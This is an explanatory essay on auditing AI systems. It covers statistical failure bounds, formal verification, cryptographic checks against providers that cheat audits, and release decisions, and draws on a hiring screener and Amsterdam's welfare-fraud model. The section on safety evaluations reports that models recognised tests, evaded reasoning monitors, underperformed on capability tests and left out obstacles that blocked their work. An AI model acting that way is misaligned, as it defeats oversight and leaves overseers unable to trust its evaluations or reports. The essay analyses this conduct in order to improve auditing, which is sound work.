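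Certificates can also show that a model is unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues tested Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, on driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, and found with high confidence that at most 10% of its responses were safe. They also found, with 95% confidence, that a small Qwen-3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under prompts designed to extract it. An auditor can act more easily on a high minimum failure rate than on a low maximum, because a high minimum shows that the model fails often on at least one kind of prompt.

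### What 300 clean answers establish

Suppose an auditor draws 300 independent prompts at random and the model gives no harmful answers. If the true probability of a harmful answer is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

So the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 1% of such prompts. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts tested.

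| Prompts without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 22 | 13% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

The first two rows come from *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a study of when language models should decline to answer. They show that a few dozen cases without a failure are weak evidence. A single failure in 300 prompts would raise the 1% limit to about 1.6%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version of the formula, which gives a limit of 1.2% for 300 answers without a failure. A report should therefore name the version it uses.

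A 1% limit may still allow a lot of harm. If users send a million prompts of this kind a day, it allows up to 10,000 harmful answers.

The limit also holds only if the prompts are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten questions are not 300 independent prompts. If a developer fixes the model after each failure and retests it on the same prompts, passing them all does not establish the 1% limit.

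A language model picks its words partly by chance, so Nazeri and colleagues studied repeated answers to one fixed prompt. The model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, where temperature is the setting that controls this randomness. An auditor who collects 300 answers to one prompt therefore learns only about that prompt at that temperature, and needs different prompts to learn how the model behaves more broadly.

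Nazeri and colleagues rely on an outside judge to decide which answers are harmful. The judge could be a list of banned words, another AI model or a human moderator. If it misses half of all harmful answers, a 1% limit on flagged answers allows 2% of answers to be harmful.

Suppose the employer replaced its hiring screener with a language model that reads CVs. To test it for bias, the auditor submits 300 random pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and the model makes the same decision on both applications in every pair. The auditor can then be 95% confident that sex alone changes the decision in at most about 1% of such pairs, and so shifts the selection rate in that population by at most about 1 percentage point. The test would still miss bias that acts through proxies for sex, such as career breaks.

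The biggest gap in this safety evidence is that attackers don't choose prompts at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might never come up in millions of random draws, yet thousands of people could use it once someone publishes it. Random sampling is therefore much better for assessing the risk from accidents and ordinary use than from deliberate misuse.

### Safety evaluations and models that recognise a test

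Before releasing a frontier model, developers usually run capability and alignment tests. Capability tests measure what the model can do, such as finding weaknesses in software. Alignment tests measure whether it behaves as its developer intends, for example when a simulated job gives it a chance to break the rules. Developers publish many of the results in a document called a system card.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. An auditor should therefore test a model with the instructions it will have in the product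 customers use.

The main weakness of such tests is that a model may detect that it is being tested. According to the system card for these models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. If it does behave differently, the test no longer represents ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises 270 of 300 test prompts and behaves well on those only because it recognises them. Only the other 30 prompts are evidence about ordinary use, and the auditor may not know which ones they are. If the model's answers to all 30 are clean, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 clean answers would otherwise support.

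Capability tests have the opposite problem. A model that recognises that it is being tested might underperform, so a low score is poor evidence that it lacks a dangerous ability.

An auditor can report results separately for the tests that the model appeared to recognise, and compare them with records of its behaviour in real work. But if the developer looks for signs of recognition only in the model's written reasoning, it will miss cases where the model recognises a test without mentioning it there. Records of real work may also not exist before release.

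### The case for "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers want to replace much of this testing with guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

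For ACAS Xu, the world model would describe how aircraft move after a turn, and the specification would set a minimum distance between them. A proof could then cover collisions, which the 2017 proofs did not.

Critics doubt that formal verification can work for more general systems. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to rules and symbols, while the physical world is too complex for anyone to describe as completely as a strong guarantee requires. Even a flawless proof could fail to protect anyone if its model of the world is inaccurate.

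The proposal partly addresses this objection. The world model needs to describe only the effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should be cautious and include more outcomes than could really happen. Engineers can do this for an aircraft by assuming that another pilot might make any turn their aircraft is capable of. But a chatbot's effects depend on what people do with its answers, and a model that allowed for everything they might do would rule out most useful answers about chemistry or medicine. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for controllers with a narrow job than for general-purpose assistants.

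### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs are becoming much easier to get. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement in complexity theory that had been open since the late 1970s. As Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both came with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. An auditor who has a checked proof doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it or the developer that ran the AI.

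AI is also improving the tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to create a verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and gave no wrong answers. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) used AI agents to write a specification and a machine-checked proof for the software around a model, with a safeguard against specifications that are true by definition. If this continues, proofs may soon cover larger networks and much more of the ordinary software in AI products.

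But no prover can prove a false statement. If a language model gives a harmful answer to even one prompt, then "this model never gives harmful answers" is false. Better AI will only find the counterexample sooner, which would still help a developer fix the model.

Writing the specification remains the harder problem. Mathematicians had agreed on the exact meaning of VP ≠ VNP decades before anyone proved it, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harmful or biased text. A developer could ask an AI to prove that its chatbot never produces a phrase from a banned list. The proof might be easy and correct, but the chatbot could still explain how to make a poison without using those phrases.

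AI can help draft specifications. Chaudhary and colleagues found that leading language models could write correct *Lumos* programs without seeing examples. A program counted as correct if it generated the requested prompts, but those prompts could still leave out situations that matter. In the ACAS Xu case, it took people who knew how the system should behave to recognise that the "violations" in 35 networks were acceptable.

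## Making sure the audited model is the one in use

A developer can pass an audit dishonestly by sending the auditor's test cases to a fair model and its customers' cases to a different one. It can also use one model for both but change some of the answers when it detects an audit, as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions only when their software detected an official test. In both cases, people at the company decide to cheat, whereas a language model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to.

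*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) recounts a similar case that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta runs a public library of advertisements, which regulators search for fraud. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were using, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found. The regulators then found fewer scams in the library, and Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

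### How few answers a company has to change

Godinot and colleagues show that hiding a gap in selection rates takes at least this many false answers:

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of people in the smaller group

The hiring screener's trial had 200 men and 200 women and showed a gap of 10 percentage points in selection rates. If the limit is 5 points, the developer can pass by falsely reporting 10 rejected women as selected (0.05 × 200), which raises the women's rate from 40% to 45%. Cheating is even easier with small groups. With 20 Black women in the test, two false answers would reduce a 15-point gap to 5.

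An auditor can mix in check queries whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose 20 of the 400 applications are check queries, the developer can't tell which, and it changes 10 answers at random. The auditor then has about a 40% chance of catching at least one false answer. Raising that to 95% takes about 120 check queries.

Godinot and colleagues also propose having the company answer a much larger set of queries than the auditor will use. The auditor then retrieves only some of the answers, using encryption to hide from the company which ones. If the larger set contains 2,000 men and 2,000 women, the company would need about 100 false answers instead of 10 to narrow the gap by 5 points. The auditor doesn't need access to the model, and the company doesn't have to modify it.

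Check queries need a source of true answers. Once a product is on sale, the auditor can get them by posing as an ordinary customer. This isn't possible for a screener that hasn't launched, because it has no customers yet.

### Checking answers against prior knowledge

Auditors can instead use what they know about the task. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the auditor independently collects cases with known right answers. The auditor then checks whether the company's answers are fair and about as accurate as a good model's would be. Falsifying answers to close a fairness gap usually makes some of them wrong, so cheating tends to raise the error rate.

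This limits cheating more when the auditor tolerates less error. Suppose an honest screener is wrong on 60 of 400 test applications, or 15%. If the auditor accepts an error rate of up to 20%, the developer can add 20 wrong answers unnoticed, twice as many as it needs. If the auditor accepts only 16%, the developer can add 4, enough to hide a gap of only 2 percentage points. But a limit that tight may lead the auditor to accuse an honest developer whose model is slightly worse than expected.

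Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the defence fails completely in two situations. If the company knows the auditor's right answers, it can always choose responses that look both fair and accurate, so a public dataset offers no protection. The defence also fails if the auditor's right answers show no gap between the groups. If equal shares of men and women are suitable, for example, falsely selecting more women may bring the company's answers closer to the right ones, so the auditor has no reason to suspect manipulation.

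The researchers tested the method on census data from Minnesota, where models predicted whether someone had a job, and on photographs of celebrities, where models predicted attributes such as smiling. To imitate a dishonest company, they applied four standard techniques for making models fairer only to the answers the auditor would see. These techniques could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups.

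They then set the auditor's tolerance at the error rate of the best model they had trained for each task, and varied the number of queries from 100 to 5,000. For smiling, the gap a company could hide shrank to zero as the queries increased. In the other three cases, a company could still hide some unfairness even at 5,000 queries. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models have similar error rates and the auditor can set a tight limit. Hiring is probably closer to the hard cases, since experienced recruiters often disagree about who is suitable.

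### How commitments and zero-knowledge proofs work

Even if a company answers every audit question honestly, it can replace the model the next day. Cryptography can verify that later decisions come from the model the auditor examined, without revealing the model to anyone.

The first step is a commitment, a short string that the company gives to the auditor. The company's software calculates the string from the model's weights and a random number. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the company can't feasibly find different weights that match it. The company therefore can't swap the model and claim that it had committed to the new one.

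A zero-knowledge proof then lets the company show that a statement about the committed model is true while revealing nothing else. In a common illustration, someone wants to convince a colour-blind friend that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. The friend hides both balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Someone who sees the colours can always tell whether the friend swapped them, while someone guessing would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend is eventually convinced that the balls differ but never learns which one is red.

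The company can prove that the committed model has a certain property, or that it produced a particular decision for a particular applicant. To do this, the company expresses the calculation as a long list of arithmetic steps and proves that the committed weights satisfy all of them. If the claim is false, the company has a negligible chance of producing an acceptable proof. A proof about a decision lets the applicant check that it came from the committed model.

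### FairProof: a certificate for each person

Yadav and colleagues' FairProof system gives each person a decision, a certificate of individual fairness, and a proof that both came from the committed model. The certificate is a distance, and anyone whose unprotected characteristics are within that distance of the person's would get the same decision, regardless of sex or other protected attributes.

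For example, the toy screener requires five years of experience from men and six from women. An applicant with eight years exceeds the men's threshold by three years and the women's by two, so the certificate is two years, the smaller margin.

A neural network with ReLU units divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear formula in each. FairProof starts in the applicant's region and works outwards, always crossing the nearest border, until it reaches one where the decision changes. It does this for every value of the protected attribute and reports the shortest distance it finds. Calculating exact distances inside a proof would be slow, so FairProof uses a simpler formula that may understate the model's fairness but never overstates it.

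Yadav and colleagues tested the system on income and credit data, using networks with two hidden layers and at most 10 hidden units. After some preparation, producing a proof took between 1.2 and 4.9 minutes per person on average, and checking it took seconds. For one of the credit datasets, the proof was only 43.5 kilobytes. At four minutes each, certificates for all 400 applicants in the screener's trial would take about 27 hours. Network size is a bigger obstacle, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of units, making the method impractical for large networks. The researchers also assumed a standard commitment and did not build one.

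### OATH: a certificate for groups

Franzese and colleagues designed OATH to prove group fairness, and published it in 2025 as *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*. It works with any model that produces a score, provided someone has a way to prove that the model calculated the score correctly. It has three stages:

1. Before launch, the company commits to its model and a dataset, and proves that the gap between groups on that dataset is below a public limit.
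2. When a customer submits a case, the company returns a signed decision. The customer sends the auditor a commitment to the case and the decision, which reveals neither.
3. Later, the company proves that the gap across all recorded decisions is below the limit. The auditor picks a random sample from each group, and the company proves that the committed model made those decisions and that nobody has altered the records.

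If the company falsifies enough decisions to shift the measured gap by ε, and the auditor samples ν decisions from each group, the company's chance of escaping detection is at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. With 3,800 decisions from each group, the chance of shifting the gap by one percentage point undetected is at most about 5 in a billion. For a quarter of a point, it is at most just under 1%.

Customers wait only about 0.23 seconds, because the slow proofs come later. For a simple logistic regression model, the first stage took 10 to 157 seconds on a laptop and the third took about 83 minutes. For an image network with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds of computing per decision, averaged over a million decisions. That adds up to about 112 days of computing for all million. The proof is also an exchange between the company and one auditor, so it doesn't leave a file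 that anyone else can check.

Most of OATH's protection comes after launch. In the first stage, the company may choose a dataset on which its model looks fair, and the auditor discovers this only in the third stage, when real people have already received decisions. For a pre-deployment audit, the auditor should supply the dataset, which OATH allows. The first stage also lets the company set a separate score threshold for each group, so a model can pass even if it uses sex directly and fails the strict test of individual fairness.

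### What newer systems have improved

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the gap between groups without running the model on individual cases. It uses the committed weights and statistics about the population, such as how far the groups' averages differ on each input. It produced a proof for a network with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The true gap may be well below the limit, so a fair model can still get a poor result.

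In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) adapted the bound-propagation method used by today's leading verifiers. Their system, PANDA, proves that small changes to one input would not change the model's answer. On the one FairProof network they tested, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, but its 4-megabyte proof was larger and slower to check. These times exclude the cryptography that keeps the weights secret, which the researchers expect to add only a small constant factor.

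| System | What the company proves | Largest model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | How different someone could be from a given person and still be sure of the same decision | 130 parameters | 1 to 5 minutes per person |
| OATH | The gap between groups is below a limit on recorded decisions | 42.5 million parameters (estimated) | 0.23 seconds per customer, plus 83 minutes to 112 days of computing |
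| FairZK | The gap is below a limit for a population with stated statistics | 47 million parameters | About 6 minutes per model |
| PANDA | Small changes to one input do not change the answer | 2.9 million parameters | Under 6 minutes per input |

*ZK-SR117* (2026) describes a test that split 32,768 real mortgage applications into 32 batches and proved the gap between groups for each batch in under 4 seconds. The combined result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap. Such proofs are now fast enough for many models that make decisions from application forms, but they are still far from practical for frontier models.

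### Simpler ways to detect a switch

A file hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file in seconds or minutes. Changing a single weight in the model changes the hash. The auditor records the hash of the model it tested and later compares it with the hash of the model in use. The screener's auditor should also record hashes of the settings that contain the threshold, since a developer can change who gets an interview without touching the model. This check is weak if the developer calculates the second hash, because it can send the first one again.

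Secure hardware can remove some of that dependence. A protected part of the processor runs the model and signs a statement of which software it loaded, which a customer can check against the audited version. Godinot and colleagues object that this requires trusting the chip's manufacturer and that its physical requirements rule it out in many regulatory settings.

During an on-site inspection, the auditor can follow an application through the live system and calculate the model's hash there. Following the application also reveals filters or manual steps that the hash doesn't cover. But the inspection establishes only what the company was running that day.

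Spot checks can detect whether the model has been replaced after launch. The auditor keeps some test applications and their results, resubmits the applications through the ordinary application page, and compares the decisions. If a replacement model decides 5% of such applications differently, resubmitting 60 gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one changed decision. The test applications have to look like ordinary ones, or the developer can recognise them and send them to the audited model.

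For the hiring screener, hashes, one inspection and regular spot checks would probably be enough, and much cheaper than cryptographic proofs. The contract should require the developer to report every update, because otherwise the auditor can't tell a routine improvement from a deliberate switch. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when the developer won't let anyone see the model, or when many customers need evidence and can't all inspect the model themselves.

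### What a valid proof can still get wrong

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't help if the property it proves was badly chosen, and its secrecy can make that mistake harder to notice. For example, someone who receives only a proof that a screener ignores sex may not notice that it counts only the years since an applicant's last career break, which an auditor could see by reading the documentation.

Misleading data cause a similar problem, because a company can prove that its model is fair on a dataset that doesn't resemble its real applicants. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) judges six of nine published schemes, not including FairProof or OATH, at least partly vulnerable to certifying a property that doesn't hold on new data. It recommends test data that are independent of the model and its training.

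The auditor may be dishonest too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers an auditor who colludes with the company, and points out that a proof can show that the auditor calculated a result correctly without showing that the calculation used the model's real answers.

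## From audit evidence to a decision to release

An audit can end with a pass on one test, a fail on another and several open questions. Someone then has to decide whether those results are good enough to start using the system on people. That decision depends partly on the law, because each rule requires its own kind of evidence.

### Matching evidence to the legal question

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute (US lawyers call it disparate treatment). A proof that changing an applicant's recorded sex never changes the decision is about the best evidence a developer could offer against that charge. It helps much less against a charge of disparate impact, which depends on outcomes.

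| Question | Evidence to collect | What a proof can add |
|---|---|---|
| Did the applicant's sex itself change the decision? | Pairs of applications that differ only in sex | An answer for every pair in the stated range, but nothing about recruiters or proxies |
| Does the screener select women at a lower rate? | Selection rates, with their uncertainty | Rates for an assumed population |
| Does the job justify the gap? | Studies comparing scores with job performance | Nothing |
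| Would a less harmful screener work as well? | Selection rates and accuracy of retrained versions | Little |
| Has the employer met New York City's Local Law 144? | Selection rates and impact ratios from real or test data | An optional extra |
| Has the developer met the EU AI Act's testing duty? | Results against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Possibly one of those results |

An employer in New York City that published a proof instead of impact ratios would break the law, even if the proof were flawless. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection describes the required statistics as a minimum, so an auditor may include a proof as well.

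The EU's rules are more flexible. The amended AI Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the developer's documentation to describe its testing methods, the metrics it used for "potentially discriminatory impacts", and any solutions it adopted where it did not apply an official standard. A developer could choose the share of pairs in which sex changes the decision as a metric, set the threshold at zero, and file a proof that the system meets it as the result. The Act would still require the developer to test the system.

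The Act's articles on testing, documentation and conformity assessment do not mention formal verification, and neither do its annexes on documentation and assessment procedures. New York City's guidance on bias audits doesn't either. Some technical standards do cover it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. In aviation, DO-333, a 2011 supplement, lets manufacturers use formal analysis in place of some software tests. Neither standard addresses discrimination, so a developer who files a fairness proof has to explain why it counts as evidence.

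### An assurance case for the hiring screener

An assurance case is one way to give that explanation. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. It contains a claim, the evidence for it, and reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claim and what assumptions that depends on.

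Suppose the employer wants to use the hiring screener for accounting jobs, with an interview threshold of 70. The developer has proved that recorded sex never changes the score. The audit plan required the whole 95% interval for the impact ratio to lie above 0.8. The main claim is that this version of the screener, at this threshold, does not unlawfully disadvantage women who apply for accounting jobs at this employer.

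| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sex never changes the score | A proof covering every permitted application | Real applications stay within the ranges that the proof covers, and rounding makes no difference | Supported |
| Women's selection rate is at least four-fifths of men's | A trial with 200 men and 200 women: ratio 0.80, interval 0.64 to 1.00 | Future applicants resemble those in the trial, and recruiters follow the score | Not supported |
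| The job justifies any remaining gap, and no equally good screener would reject fewer women | None yet | The performance ratings used to check the scores are not themselves biased | Not supported |
| The employer runs the version that the auditor tested | Matching file hashes, an inspection and spot checks | The developer reports every update | Supported |

The proof rules out direct use of sex, and the hashes show that the proof applies to the software in use. To answer a claim of disparate impact, the employer must also show either that the gap is small or that the job justifies it, and so far it has shown neither. The main claim therefore fails, although half of the table's entries look fine. Based on the table, the employer should next test more applicants, study job performance or change the model.

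The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may collect only favourable evidence. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Someone who gains nothing from the release should therefore look for flaws in the argument, starting with its assumptions.

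### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had most of the evidence needed for an assurance case for its welfare-fraud model, but the model still failed on real applicants. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced.

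The city wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find errors in a larger share of them. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Debt was a concern because people who receive more than they are entitled to must pay back the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

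Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits. The developers left out sex, age and nationality, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in that data. The labels depended on subjective judgement, and more than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice.

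The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share", the proportion of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It chose this measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. Figures for the original model show how much the choice mattered:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
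| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants, and by the last it was harder on Dutch ones.

For its first realistic test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

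The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. They did the opposite for cases that had not deserved it. This weakened the link the model had learned between being flagged and inputs that correlate with nationality. Most of the gap disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

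The correction covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model could still discriminate against groups such as women with a migration background.

The consultancy Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and its Personal Data Commission all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients, did not. Its feedback led the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

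In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was barely better at picking applications that deserved a closer look.

The published accounts differ on the caseworkers' role in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening, which left the city with no current human decisions to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center writes that a person also reviewed every application. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's own entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, an enforcement employee checked the model's label before any full investigation.

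The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on data in which half the cases deserved investigation, whereas few of the applicants did. The city could have raised the threshold to correct this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 146 women and 120 men, it would have wrongly flagged women 22% more often, but z would be only about 1.75, below the usual 1.96 cutoff for statistical significance.

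Even if the result was due to chance, the city still needed evidence that the model was fair. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

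### Release, change, restrict or refuse

Release makes sense when evidence supports every claim on which the main claim depends. The screener is not there yet.

The developer could change the model, for example by retraining it without data on career breaks. The auditor should then test the new version on people who were not in the first trial. Suppose it selects 200 of 400 men and 190 of 400 women. The impact ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.10, which meets the audit plan's requirement. Amsterdam seems to have checked its correction only on cases it already had. A second trial that ran the reweighted model on new applications, without acting on the results, might have exposed the problem before anyone was investigated because of it.

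Restricting use means limiting the system to what the evidence covers. The employer could use the screener only for accounting jobs, send applications outside the proof's ranges to a recruiter, or have a recruiter review every rejected application. A restriction works only if someone enforces it. If recruiters have 30 seconds to review each rejected application, the review will probably change little.

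Refusal is right when no version passes, or when the purpose is unacceptable however well the model performs. De Zwart rejected Smart Check for the second reason and suggested that the city instead look for people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied. The fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established once it has happened, and that preventing fraud might be a better use of effort. Her first point, if taken strictly, would rule out almost any system that makes decisions about people, so it is a better argument for small, reversible trials than for refusing everything.

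Refusing to release a system also means keeping whatever it would have replaced. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whose errors disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". He has a point about the caseworkers, but the pilot gave the city little reason to prefer the model. It led to more investigations and was not noticeably better at choosing which cases to investigate.

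### Who should decide

The auditor should report whether the system met the criteria and leave the release decision to someone else. An auditor who approves a launch has a reason to defend that approval at the next audit. The decision also depends on benefits and drawbacks that the audit did not measure.

For the hiring screener, the developer decides whether to sell it and the employer decides whether to use it. Each should name one senior person who can say no and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. Amsterdam got this part right, since an elected official overruled a project team that wanted to continue. But city council members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the pilot was originally due to start. The people the system would screen could advise on the project but not stop it. De Koning doubted that the Participation Council would ever have agreed. That is a reason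 not to automatically give such a body a veto, but the city could at least have been required to answer its objections publicly before going ahead.

The AI Act requires that the risks left after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", and for most systems the developer makes that judgement. Where the Act requires an outside body to assess the system, that body must refuse a certificate if the system does not meet the requirements, and it must give detailed reasons. It can also attach conditions to a certificate, which amounts to a restricted release.

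### What to publish

A useful public record lets an outsider check the decision as well as the test. For the screener it would contain:

- the version, the threshold, the jobs covered and the date on which the approval lapses
- the criteria, and the date on which the auditor fixed them
- results for each group with their uncertainty, including the number of applicants whose sex is unknown and any groups left out
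- the assurance case, with the claims that failed
- who paid the auditor, who made the decision, and the main objections to it

The record also has to be updated when the facts change. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last edited in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. The entry omits the pilot's results, which contradict much of this.

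In other ways Amsterdam was unusually open. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city released the model and its code. Privacy law barred it from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned only totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, partly because it could no longer recreate the original split between training and test data. An auditor should save the data split, the code and the test scores, even if the public never sees them. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* (2025) reports that the lawyer Y. Douglas Yang expects a vendor's initial bias tests to become the minimum an employer in California should have on file.

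### When to audit again

A change to the system or to the people it screens may invalidate only some of the evidence, so a repeat audit can sometimes reuse the rest.

| Change | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new threshold | The proof that recorded sex never changes the score | Selection rates, which the auditor can recalculate from saved scores |
| A new model version | Nothing about the old model's behaviour, until someone checks it again | The proof, the selection rates and the hashes |
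| A new population, such as applicants for nursing jobs | The proof, if applications stay within its ranges | Selection rates, and the evidence that the scores predict performance in the new job |
| A new role for recruiters | Tests of the model alone | A trial of the whole selection process |

The wording of a proof affects how long it remains applicable. A proof about the score still holds if the threshold changes, but a proof about decisions at a threshold of 70 does not cover a threshold of 52.

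A change in the applicant population is the easiest trigger to miss, because the software itself hasn't changed. The employer can watch for it by comparing new applications with those in the trial. For instance, if 10% of the trial's applicants had a career break, the plan could require a new audit once the share among recent applicants passes 15%.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment for only some of these changes. The change must be a "substantial modification", meaning a change to the system that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. An employer that makes such a change takes on the developer's duties. If a system keeps learning while in use, changes that the developer planned and documented in advance do not count. A different pool of applicants may not count either, since the system is the same.

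A fixed expiry date means a system is reassessed even if nobody has noticed a change in it. Certificates from outside bodies last at most four years for the uses listed in Annex III, but the hiring screener doesn't need one. New York City's one-year limit would apply to the screener if it were used there, although a developer that updates its model every month could go through a dozen versions before the next audit.
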